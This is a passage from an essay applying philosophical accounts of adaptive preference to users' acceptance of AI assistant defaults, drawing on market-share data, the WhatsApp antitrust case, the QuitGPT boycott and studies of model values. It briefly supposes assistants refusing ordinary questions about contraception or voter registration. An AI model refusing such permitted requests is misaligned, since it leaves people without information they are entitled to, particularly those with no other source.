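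The three definitions can lead to different verdicts about the same person. Suppose a woman's parents allowed her to train only as a doctor, and she came to love medicine. Khader would have little reason to call her preference adaptive, since being a doctor is compatible with flourishing. On Terlazzo's account it could be suspect, because she had no other worthwhile career to consider when she formed it. On Begon's distinction, the question is whether her parents owed her a choice, and her love of the job does not settle that. Her situation is closer than Jayamma's to that of many AI users, who may have got something good without having had much choice about it.

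### Which AI defaults affect a central capability?

None of these writers was discussing AI, and most AI defaults have little to do with the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. Whether an assistant is chatty or terse by default is a matter of taste, and for most people its refusal to write erotica is too.

Other defaults could affect practical reason or political participation. An assistant might refuse to explain how to register to vote, or how to appeal when the state withdraws a benefit. It might leave out one side's best arguments whenever a user asked about a moral question, without saying so. In OpenAI's example, a business instructs the model to argue against affirmative action, which could affect users in the same way if they took the result for a balanced account. A refusal to discuss contraception could affect bodily health.

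The harm these defaults do depends on what else a person can use. Someone with a library, a doctor and a search engine loses a few minutes when an assistant refuses to answer a question about contraception. The same refusal may be serious for a girl whose phone is her only private source of information. Judging whether a default is harmful therefore requires knowing who uses it and what else they have.

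Political neutrality is hard to judge by its effect on central capabilities. An assistant that sets out both sides of the argument over a wealth tax seems to support practical reason, but so does one that takes a side, gives its reasons and lets the user argue back. If either is enough, a person who has adapted to one has not lost a central capability, even if she once wanted the other.

This is one reason the analogy with malnutrition or illiteracy fails. Malnutrition harms people even after they stop complaining about it, and people who cannot read are at a disadvantage whether or not they mind. Most AI defaults do no comparable damage. If a user no longer minds her assistant's cautious tone, most of the harm may be gone too. Few people would also seriously dispute that everyone should have enough to eat, whereas the respondents whose answers Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed disagreed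 about whether an AI model should have guardrails at all.

Sen could also check what people said against longevity, sex ratios or medical records. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for the values in an AI system. They could test whether people who use a neutral assistant understand opposing arguments better, or vote less often. Those results would be useful, but they would not show whether an assistant ought to be neutral.

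People have also had less time to adapt to AI defaults. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so every adult who uses it remembers making decisions without it. A user may have adapted to a default, but she can compare it with how she decided before, which makes her more like Elster's fox than like someone deprived since childhood.

Sen's point about reports carries over better than the comparison with hunger does. Complaints about an AI default depend on how many users would object to it and how many of those know it is a default. Suppose 30% of one assistant's users would object to how it handles some question if they understood it, but only one in ten of them realises that anyone chose the setting. At most 3% of users will complain about it. If 10% of another assistant's users would object and half of them know about the setting, up to 5% will complain. A developer who compared the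 two complaint rates could conclude that the first default was more popular, although the share of users who would object to it is three times as large. As in Bihar, few people would report the problem because few could recognise it, and their wants need not have adapted.

Whether the politics teacher who came to prefer a neutral assistant has an adaptive preference depends on the definition. Her preference may be adaptive on the narrow, three-part definition, but it is not on Khader's, because nothing about a neutral assistant conflicts with her basic flourishing. Terlazzo's account would require knowing more about her options. She had only one assistant at work, but she could still bring an opinionated newspaper column into class or argue a position herself, so her options for teaching were not poor. Begon's distinction leaves open whether teachers are entitled to a say in how the assistant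 behaves. If they are, the teacher keeps that entitlement even if she is satisfied and her preference is informed and good for her.

Her pupils may be in a different position. A child who starts using the school's assistant at seven, and meets no other kind, will have no earlier preference to compare with the one she has at sixteen. She is more like the women Nussbaum describes than like her teacher in this respect, although her loss is unlike theirs.

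## When is staying with an AI system adaptation, and when is it making do?

When the politics teacher says she prefers the neutral assistant, she may be comparing it with the arguing assistant she once wanted, a search engine, or no assistant at all. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch (2020) argues that nobody can tell whether a preference is adaptive without knowing which options the person is comparing. He thinks most writers on the subject have neglected this question, even in their standard examples.

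### A preference over what?

Enoch finds Donald Bruckner's definition in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) too loose. It says, roughly, that an adaptive preference is one a person has adjusted to her feasible options. Enoch imagines a teenager with some talent for music and philosophy, who would rank composer first among careers, philosopher second and lawyer third. She discovers that she will never compose great music, so she goes into philosophy. She preferred philosophy to law all along, and this discovery has not changed that, though philosophers often treat such cases as textbook adaptive preferences. Her preference is adaptive in an interesting sense only if she comes to hold that she would choose philosophy even if she could have been a great composer.

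Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, reads Nussbaum's brick-kiln worker, Jayamma, similarly. On Baber's reading, Jayamma would most like a better job, but none is available, and she would rather do her present job calmly than angrily, so she stays calm. Baber accuses Nussbaum of speculating about what Jayamma believed, though Baber's own reading also depends on Nussbaum's account of Jayamma.

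A person's contentment with something can change without changing how they rank it against the alternatives. Enoch cites work by the philosopher Peter Railton on people with colostomy bags. Those with permanent bags report more well-being than they had expected to, and more than people with temporary bags, which suggests that they have got used to the bags. Yet they would still prefer to live without one. Similarly, though the application to AI is not Enoch's, a user's satisfaction score could rise from 5 to 8 over a year even though she would still swap her assistant for another.

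Enoch also distinguishes adaptation from learning how much effort or risk an option involves. If the fox finds that he can reach the grapes only by an exhausting and risky climb, he may sensibly give up while still preferring to have them, other things being equal. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, likewise argues that someone who stops pursuing a thing because it is too expensive has not adapted unless she also stops preferring it.

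This holds even when leaving is unjustly hard. John Stuart Mill thought the state should leave polygamous Mormon marriages alone because the women entered them voluntarily. Enoch asks what such a woman prefers her marriage to. If she would rather be a man's third wife than remain unmarried in the same community, her preference need not be adaptive. If she would choose the marriage over life in a more equal society, even if she could have that life, her preference probably is adaptive. She may also stay because she would lose too much by leaving. In that case she may be reasoning well about losses that nobody should have imposed on her, and the injustice lies in her options rather than in her preferences. Enoch adds that taking away the best of her bad options, without changing anything else, would wrong her further.

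Some philosophers use "adaptive preference" more broadly. Khader's taxonomy includes forced trade-offs, which *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* illustrates with a mother who cannot feed her ten-year-old daughter and marries her to a man with a secure income. The mother knows the marriage is harmful and does not think it good. The paper argues that such cases need different remedies from cases in which preferences have changed, and that people with few options are wronged further if others refuse to take their word for why they acted. Both points favour the narrower usage here. A user who is making do needs a better option, and trying to correct her preferences would be useless and rather insulting.

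False belief is harder to separate from adaptation, because one has to ask where the belief came from. Enoch describes a low-paid Walmart employee who believes he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, although nobody in his family has gone to college, and who bases his political choices on that belief. His preferences are mistaken, but they may not be adaptive. The fox's belief about the grapes is also false, but he formed it only because he could not reach them, so Enoch still counts his preference as adaptive.

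### Five versions of the teacher

The teacher told her colleague that she would not choose the arguing assistant even if the school offered it. This sounds like the comparison Enoch asks for, but she may mean only that changing now would be too much trouble. She has spent a year writing lessons around the neutral assistant, and she would still have to do the work of switching if the school offered the other one.

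If so, she is making do, because she would pick the assistant that argues if both were set up and she had lessons ready for each. Her acceptance shows that the neutral assistant is better than the alternatives she actually has, which may include having no assistant. It doesn't show that she thinks neutrality is the better default, and in fact she thinks it is the worse one.

A teacher who makes do might also stop complaining. Breakey describes a kind of resignation in which people learn that nothing they do improves their situation, so their preferences no longer move them to act. If the teacher had asked the school twice for a different setting and heard nothing, she might not ask again. The developer would then count her among the users with no complaints, although she still wants a different setting.

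In another version, the teacher wrongly believes that every assistant behaves alike, so she assumes her colleague is asking about a product that doesn't exist and gives the question little thought. Baber notes that people sometimes settle for less because they reasonably but falsely believe they cannot do better. A person can also be unaware of what she prefers, like a student who chooses Spanish but would have chosen Sanskrit if she had heard of it.

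The significance of the teacher's acceptance depends on how she formed her belief. If she tried three assistants and all happened to be neutral, she has made an ordinary mistake, which a demonstration could correct. Her acceptance is then evidence of little beyond what she thinks is on the market. If she formed the belief because it made it easier to stop looking, she is more like the fox, and her false belief is itself an adaptation.

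Suppose instead that she learned from using the assistant. She noticed that when it gave no verdict, more of her pupils committed to one and defended it. She changed her mind because of what she found out about the assistant, so she has not adapted, even though she had no alternative all year. Her acceptance is evidence in favour of the default and comes closest to endorsement.

Even this evidence has limits. She discovered the unexpected merits of neutrality by watching the neutral assistant in class, but she has had no such chance with the one that argues. She has also learned only about teaching politics, so she could consistently think that an assistant should be neutral with her pupils and give a straight answer to an adult who asks for one.

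The teacher might also have trained herself to like the assistant. Perhaps she decided that resenting it was spoiling her work, and deliberately noticed what it did well until she no longer minded it. This is character planning, so Elster would not call her preference adaptive. Enoch would, because his definition covers both conscious and unconscious changes, although he sees some truth in Elster's distinction.

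Whichever label is right, Enoch's discussion of reasons helps explain what the teacher's acceptance lacks. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he distinguishes reasons that concern the thing a person wants from reasons that concern the state of wanting it. If someone offers a man a lot of money to believe that the number of stars is even, the man has a reason to believe it but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the teacher had a good reason to like the neutral assistant, since liking it would make her happier at work, but this is not a reason to think that neutrality is good. Her acceptance shows that she has decided to live contentedly with the default. It would become endorsement only if, while looking for things to like, she found some that convinced her.

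In the last version, she lowered her opinion of the assistant that argues because she couldn't have it. She had learned nothing new about it and had not planned to stop wanting it. Breakey's account suggests three ways this could have happened. In one, which Breakey calls sour grapes, she came to believe without evidence that such an assistant would confuse her pupils. In another, she got into the habit of dwelling on its defects whenever anyone mentioned it, while still wanting it. Breakey thinks this habit best fits Elster's examples because it explains why people overshoot and why they change back quickly once the option appears.

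Or she may want it less than she did. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to hold on to desires that one is unlikely to satisfy. He argues that it is often reasonable. His cases range from careful self-discipline to changes a person hardly notices, so training oneself and drifting differ by degree. Someone who burns old photographs after a break-up is shaping her own wants, though less methodically than a Stoic would. Colburn's two categories seemed to leave out the teacher who notices a want fading without having planned it, but Breakey's range includes her.

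In this version she sincerely approves, but her approval is poor evidence for neutrality because it depended on what the school happened to license. Enoch thinks changes like hers are often irrational in one respect, since an option does not become worse by being unavailable. But he does not think this makes people blameworthy, and thinks adapting is often a good idea.

He applies his analysis to values and principles as well as preferences. The teacher might now argue with conviction that no machine that talks to millions of people should take sides, yet hold this principle only because she lost the alternative. A principled defence of a default is therefore not enough to show that a person endorses it.

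Baber would describe some of these cases differently. She treats a preference as a disposition to choose, given the relevant information, so a fox who jumps for the grapes once he can reach them preferred them the whole time and had only suppressed his craving. She compares him to a dieter who walks past bread and cheese without longing for them but would eat both if they didn't affect her weight. By this standard, if the teacher would take the arguing assistant once it was available to her, her preference never changed, and she was wrong about it when she spoke to her colleague. Baber accepts that genuine adaptive preferences exist but thinks they are less common than many writers suggest. But her view doesn't help a developer who relies on satisfied users' reports, because on her view those reports are mistaken rather than adapted.

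### What a switching cost explains

Suppose now that the teacher can choose her own assistant. She values the neutral one she uses at 60 and a rival that argues at 70. (The numbers are invented.) To switch, she would have to rewrite her lessons and learn a new system, a burden she puts at 15 on the same scale. Switching is therefore worth 70 − 15 = 55 to her, which is less than 60, so she stays. She has not adapted, because she still ranks the rival higher and would switch if the effort involved were a burden of less than 10.

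A year later she values the rival at only 55, although it has not changed and she has learned nothing new about it. She now ranks it below her current assistant even before counting the cost of moving. If her valuation fell because moving cost too much, she has adapted. But the rival was always available, so calling her preference adaptive means treating an option as unavailable when moving to it costs too much.

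| Her situation | Value of current assistant | Value of rival | Rival's value minus cost of moving | Does she stay? | Would she stay if moving were free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making do | 60 | 70 | 55 | Yes | No |
| Adapted, with no new evidence | 60 | 55 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Learned that the rival is worse than she thought | 60 | 55 | 40 | Yes | Yes |

She stays in all three situations, so a developer who knows only that she stayed cannot tell them apart. Seeing what she would do if she could move for free would distinguish making do from the other two, but not adaptation from learning. The numbers are identical in those two cases, which differ in why her valuation fell.

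Adaptation also makes it harder for a competitor to win her over. While she was making do, a competitor could have attracted her with any improvement or discount worth more than 5. Once her valuation falls to 55, the competitor would have to offer more than 20.

The figure of 55 appears twice in this example, which could mislead an interviewer. Before she adapted, the rival was worth 55 to her after the cost of moving. If asked then what switching would be worth, she could have answered 55 without having changed her mind about the rival. The interviewer would need to ask what she thinks of the rival, leaving aside the cost of moving.

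Learning and adaptation can also combine. Suppose a fair review lowers her valuation of the rival from 70 to 63, and the remaining fall to 55 has no evidence behind it. The review alone would have left the rival ahead, at 63 against 60. She has learned something and could honestly cite the review, but her ranking would not have reversed without the further fall that no evidence supported.

Why she would lose 15 units by switching also matters, though not to whether she has adapted. Suppose she would lose 12 of them only because her current provider won't let her export her lessons. Without that restriction, she would lose just 3, the rival would be worth 67 after the move, and she would go. If the provider has no good reason for the restriction, her position is a milder version of that of the wife in Enoch's example who stays because of unjust exit costs, and she has a complaint against the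 provider whether or not her preferences are distorted.

If every user were like the teacher while she was making do, the developer would keep all of them even though they all thought the rival was better. A switching cost can therefore explain why people stay, but it cannot by itself explain why they approve, because a cost of 15 does not raise the 60 or lower the 70. It might change those numbers indirectly, since people who see no prospect of leaving have a motive to stop minding, but that is a further claim about psychology, and a high retention rate is not evidence for it.

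## How limited are the alternatives to the leading AI systems?

The teacher's switching cost was an invented number, and whether real users face anything like it depends on the market. A critic who discounts users' acceptance of a default assumes that those users have limited alternatives. Alternatives could be limited because there are few providers, because one assistant is so much easier to reach that people don't look for others, or because switching is too difficult. They could also be limited when switching is easy, if every provider has chosen the same default.

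### How concentrated is the market?

By autumn 2026 ChatGPT had reportedly reached 1.2 billion weekly users. It leads on all the usual measures, but its share ranges from under half to over four fifths depending on the measure.

Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports estimates of visits to AI assistants' websites from the analytics firm Similarweb. ChatGPT's share of visits fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 13.6% to 25.0% and Anthropic's Claude from 2.3% to 9.6%. ChatGPT's visits still rose from 5.7 billion in January to 5.9 billion in September, but its rivals grew faster. Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* points out that these estimates leave out apps, and that a visit can be one quick question or a long working session.

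The shares change when app visits are included. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports calculations by the marketing agency Graphite, which also used Similarweb data but counted visits to both websites and apps from July to September. By this count, ChatGPT has 81.4% of visits, Claude 6.8% and Gemini 5%. ChatGPT had 61 billion visits in September, about ten times the number for its website alone. If the two counts are comparable, most use of ChatGPT happens in the app.

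ChatGPT's lead is smallest when measured by number of users. In May 2026 it had 46.4% of users, against 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, according to figures from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower cited in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Huang's *State of AI 2026* (2026), written for Sensor Tower, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026.

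A common way to summarise such shares is the effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Five providers with a fifth of the market each give N = 5. One provider with 90% and ten others with 1% each give N ≈ 1.2, because squaring makes the small shares almost disappear. Applying the formula to the published figures gives these results:

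| What is counted | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Effective number of providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | October 2025 | 71.8% | 13.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 |
| Website visits | September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | 2.6 |
| Website and app visits | July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | 1.5 |
| Users | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3.2–3.3 |

The market is concentrated on all of these measures, but estimates of how concentrated differ by a factor of two. Market shares have also been changing quickly. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *New Data*, using figures from the analytics firm Apptopia, that ChatGPT's share of daily users of assistant apps in the United States fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. But ChatGPT regained almost three percentage points of website traffic share between April and September.

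A person's feasible set includes every system she could use, so these shares of actual use don't measure it. Someone counted in ChatGPT's 56.4% can open a rival's website in a few seconds. Concentration would narrow her options only indirectly, for instance if smaller providers closed for lack of users, or if she had never heard of them. Kantrowitz also reports that 20% of chatbot users used two or more of the apps at the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. Those people have an alternative. The other 80% may have one too, but their use of a single app doesn't show whether they ever considered another.

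### Assistants that come with something else

Many people get an assistant without looking for one. Google has put Gemini into Android, Chrome, Search and its office software, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) considers it almost certain that Google is steering people to Gemini this way. Microsoft has done the same with Copilot in Windows and Office. A person who uses Copilot inside Word never visits its website, so its share of website visits, only 1.5% in September, does not show how much this placement achieves. The figures also leave out Meta AI, which Meta offers in WhatsApp and its other apps, and which had more than a billion monthly users in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion* (2025).

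Competition authorities have looked closely at WhatsApp, where Meta pre-installed Meta AI in March 2025. The Italian Competition Authority opened a case that July because it suspected Meta of "imposing" the assistant on users. In October, Meta changed its terms to ban rival general-purpose assistants. The ban took effect in January 2026 and left only Meta AI. Until then, people could also message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke within WhatsApp, as the EU's competition commissioner recalled (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

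In December 2025, the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms (*Meta AI*, 2025). The European Commission began its own investigation the same month. In March, Meta let rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June, it ordered Meta to restore rivals' free access to WhatsApp within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order can last until June 2029 (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*, 2026).

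These are interim decisions. The Commission found only that Meta had "at first sight" abused a dominant position and has not ruled on the merits. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach". Italy closed its case in June because the Commission had taken over the matter, and Teleborsa's *AGCM chiude istruttoria su Meta AI* (2026) says this did not clear Meta.

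Meta's main defence was that people had many other ways to reach an assistant. Geo News' *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots* quotes a spokesperson who listed app stores, operating systems, devices and websites. The Commission rejected the argument that rivals did not need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. But the Commission was asking whether the ban would damage competition, which can happen even if every user still has alternatives. A woman who used ChatGPT through WhatsApp could easily install the ChatGPT app instead. She lost only a convenient way to reach it, so if she came to prefer Meta AI, a lack of alternatives would be a poor explanation.

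The ban could remove every alternative for her neighbour, who has never used an assistant outside WhatsApp and doesn't know that she could. We can't tell from market shares how many people are like the neighbour. Researchers could have used the ban to find out, by asking the same WhatsApp users to rank the assistants before January, during the ban and after Meta restored access.

### What does it take to leave?

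A user who switches AI assistants can take some things with her more easily than others. Old chats are text, so she can copy them. The assistant's stored memory of her is harder to move, because it may include things the assistant inferred that she never wrote down. EU data-protection law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of data they have provided to a company, which helps more with the chats than with the inferences. If she has connected the old assistant to her calendar and email, she has to connect the new one too. If her employer holds the licence, she can't switch without the employer.

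Some direct evidence about individual consumers' alternatives comes from early 2026, when a large number of them left ChatGPT at once. On Friday 27 February, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems. Anthropic had just refused a similar deal, saying it did not want its models used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before, compared with a usual daily change of 9%. Claude became the most downloaded free app in the US App Store, and users posted guides to moving their ChatGPT history across, according to Futurism's *Humongous Numbers of People Are Uninstalling ChatGPT as Anti-OpenAI Sentiment Surges*. The guides suggest that switching took some effort, but evidently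 not enough to stop these users.

The protest lasted longer than a weekend. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT uninstalls peaked in the second week of March, at about three times the app's average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and ChatGPT has led every day since, by a smaller margin than before. Claude's share of the visits that AI assistants send to other websites rose from 0.92% in January to 2.91% in March, then fell to 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026). Most of the gain therefore lasted at least a few weeks after the headlines. The Pentagon deal may not explain all of it, because Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl in February.

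The departures were small compared with ChatGPT's user base. On its website, QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, claimed about 2.5 million pledges to leave, according to Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*. Even if everyone who pledged left for good, they would make up about 0.2% of the 1.1 billion monthly users ChatGPT had in May, the same month its app passed a billion monthly users.

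The episode is good evidence that many consumers can leave when they want to. A news story about a contract was enough to move them, so switching can't have been very hard. It is weaker evidence about AI defaults, because people left over what OpenAI had agreed to do with the military, and nothing in these reports suggests that they objected to how ChatGPT answers questions about euthanasia or the wealth tax. We also learn little about those who stayed. Some approved of the deal, and others presumably never heard of it. Some may have disliked it but stayed to keep years of chats, which would put them in the same position as the teacher when she was making do.

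Users who leave can also change things for those who stay. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company was clarifying its terms to rule out domestic surveillance. If the departures contributed to this, they changed the company somewhat even for users who never considered leaving. A developer could reasonably cite this in defence of its defaults, since it means that the threat of exit constrains the developer even when few people leave. But exit works this way only when people know what they object to, and a default that quietly omits one side's best argument doesn't get the front-page coverage that the Pentagon deal did.

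### Do the providers' defaults differ?

A user who switches from ChatGPT to Claude changes companies but may not get a system with different values. Researchers have reached conclusions on this question that seem contradictory.

The best evidence that providers differ comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats, so the model has to choose between doing the task as asked and serving the business well. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models disagreed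 significantly in over 220,000 cases, and in more than 70,000 the disagreement extended across most of the models. Models from the same company tended to prioritise the same values: ethical responsibility for Claude, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok.

These numbers overstate how often an ordinary user would notice a difference, because the researchers wrote the requests to provoke disagreement and then slanted many of them towards one value. Some of the variation is also within companies. Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, and those five disagreed strongly with one another on about 26,000 requests. A user could therefore get different values by switching models within ChatGPT, or when OpenAI replaces the model she uses.

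Part of the evidence that the leading AI systems are alike comes from comparing models with people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes a study that led to the Community Alignment dataset. The researchers showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India responses to everyday requests and asked which they preferred. The responses differed along two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures: traditional versus secular values, and an emphasis on security versus self-expression. If someone writes that she is struggling with a loss, for example, one response might draw on her faith and another might say that healing takes time.

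People in all five countries varied widely in what they preferred, but the 21 models' answers varied little. When the models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the chart, and only 41% of people's scores lay in the region the models covered. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

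The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. Everyone else counts as unrepresented, whether they fell just below the threshold or far below it, and the average person was close to the middle. The figure therefore doesn't show that 59% of people dislike the answers they get. Still, all 21 models were on one side of the people they serve, so choosing among them did little to help someone on the other side.

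*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known study to find that models resemble one another, but it is less relevant to values. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

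Answers to the same request resemble each other somewhat even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of such answers had a similarity score above 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original answers exceeded it two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remains. But nobody collected people's answers to the same requests, so it isn't known whether those would have been more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to have disproved one.

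Two assistants might both compare time to a river but disagree about euthanasia, or write quite different poems but decline to discuss abortion in almost the same words. So the two studies that measured values matter more for AI defaults, and their findings are compatible. Suppose people's values range from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular), and three providers are at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A test designed to separate the providers would find real differences between them. Yet a person at 0.2 would find them all much too secular, and switching between them would make little difference to her.

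A user who wants a different answer might do better by asking for one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when models gave four answers without being asked for variety, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked for four answers that represented diverse values, this rose to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made answers more varied. The models lack variety in their defaults, but a user who knows that she can ask for consolation from her own religion will probably get it. The narrow defaults mainly affect users who take the first answer, and developers most often count those users' acceptance.

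### Five providers, fewer than two choices

The effective number can be calculated for value positions as well as companies. In this invented example, five providers have set defaults on two questions.

| Provider | Share of users | Asked about a wealth tax | Asked for explicit fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Stays neutral | Refuses |
| B | 20% | Stays neutral | Writes it |
| C | 15% | Stays neutral | Writes it |
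| D | 10% | Takes a side | Writes it |
| E | 5% | Stays neutral | Refuses |

The squared provider shares add up to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.325, so N ≈ 3.1, which looks like a reasonably competitive market. But on the wealth tax, A, B, C and E all default to neutrality, so 90% of users have an assistant that stays neutral and 10% have one that takes a side. The squared shares then add up to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so N ≈ 1.2. On explicit fiction, 55% of users have an assistant that refuses and 45% have one that doesn't, so N ≈ 2.0.

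Breaking up provider A would not help much. If all five providers had 20% of users, the effective number of providers would rise to 5, but counted by position on the wealth tax it would reach only about 1.5, because four of the five would still be neutral. A competition authority could achieve all its aims, and a user who wants an assistant that argues could still have only one provider to choose from.

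Defaults also come in bundles. A parent may want an assistant that takes a side on the wealth tax and refuses to write explicit fiction. D takes a side but writes the fiction, while A and E refuse the fiction but stay neutral. No provider offers both defaults she wants, so she will have to accept at least one she doesn't want, unless the assistant she picks lets her change the setting.

But a low effective number doesn't prove that anyone lacks a choice. It measures how users are distributed, and they may be concentrated on the same position because they prefer it. If D were free, well known and easy to move to, everyone who wanted an assistant that takes a side could have one, and the 90% with a neutral assistant might prefer neutrality. Treating their lack of variety as proof that they had adapted would assume the conclusion. A better measure would count the positions each person knows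 about and could switch to without unreasonable expense or effort. No published figure does this, and the count would vary between users.

### People who didn't choose

The market figures apply best to consumers. A consumer who pays for her own assistant or uses a free one can usually switch to several others, though they may resemble each other on the questions she cares about. Her alternatives are limited in some respects, but hardly in the way Jayamma's were at the brick kiln.

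An employee's situation is different because the employer chooses the assistant. The politics teacher uses the one her school has licensed, so for her lessons the effective number of providers is 1. Competition between OpenAI and Google affects her only through the school's choice. If the school chose on price and data protection, it may never have considered what the assistant says about a wealth tax. She can use a different assistant at home, which gives her a way to compare. But the developer will count her continued use at work as acceptance, even though she didn't make the decision to continue.

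AI systems also affect people who do not use them. One of QuitGPT's complaints, according to Outlook Business, was that the US immigration agency ICE used a tool powered by OpenAI's GPT-4 to screen résumés. If that is right, job applicants there were subject to any bias in the model's screening. They could have avoided it only by not applying, even if they had deleted ChatGPT and had many other providers to choose from.

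*Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Kane, 2026) describes a similar problem with personal data. People who want companies to collect less of it can change their settings or stop using the product, and Kane considers both false choices. Someone who turns off location tracking in a social media app still shares her location with a ride-hailing app, and someone who gives up her smartphone loses touch with her community. Kane is writing about consent to data collection, but the point applies at least as strongly to the job applicant, who has no settings to change. The figures for market share, satisfaction and retention also don't include her, so a developer can't use them as evidence about her.

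## Do people come to approve of systems they cannot leave?

People who see no prospect of leaving a provider have a motive to stop minding what they dislike about it, but they may not act on that motive. Psychologists have looked for this effect in people's views of elections, tuition fees, driving laws and their own countries, but not of AI defaults. Much of their work draws on system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. According to the theory, people want to believe that the arrangements they live under are fair, so they may defend arrangements that disadvantage them. Jost counts Elster among the theory's sources, for his work on how ideological illusions arise in individuals.

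### Liking what is likely

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California, in the week before the US presidential election of November 2000. Each survey opened with one of five invented expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. People then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

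Republicans rated each candidate higher when the forecast favoured him. Democrats rated Gore lower when he seemed likely to lose and Bush somewhat higher when he seemed likely to win, though the result for Bush was only marginally significant. The forecast made no reliable difference to people who supported neither party. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalise an outcome they expect only if they care about it.

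In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that their tuition had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing. Some read about a rise and others about a cut, and the change was either very large or small. Students rated a very large change as more desirable the more likely it was, even if it was a rise. The likelihood of a small change did not affect their ratings.

Kay and colleagues found movement towards an adaptive preference, but not the reversal that defines one. The students' shift resembles that of Elster's fox, since a higher probability does not make a fee rise any better for the student who has to pay it. But the students always rated fee cuts above fee rises, and only the gap between the two ratings narrowed.

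### Feeling stuck

A more direct test is to tell people that they will find it hard to leave. In *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality*, Laurin (2008) had some Canadians read an invented report that moving out of Canada would become harder in the coming years, while others read that it would become easier. In one experiment, 28 women and 26 men then read that male graduates in Canada earned more than female graduates and paid off their student debts sooner. They rated two explanations for this from 1 to 9: genuine differences between men and women, and unfairness in Canadian society.

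| Women's average rating of each explanation | Leaving will be easier | Leaving will be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine differences between men and women | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unfairness in Canadian society | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The difference in the first row was statistically significant, but the one in the second was only marginally so. The men also believed the report, but it did not affect their explanations. Laurin suggests that an injustice threatens people only if it could harm them, and more so if they can't get away from it, so women who felt stuck had a reason to see the pay gap as fair.

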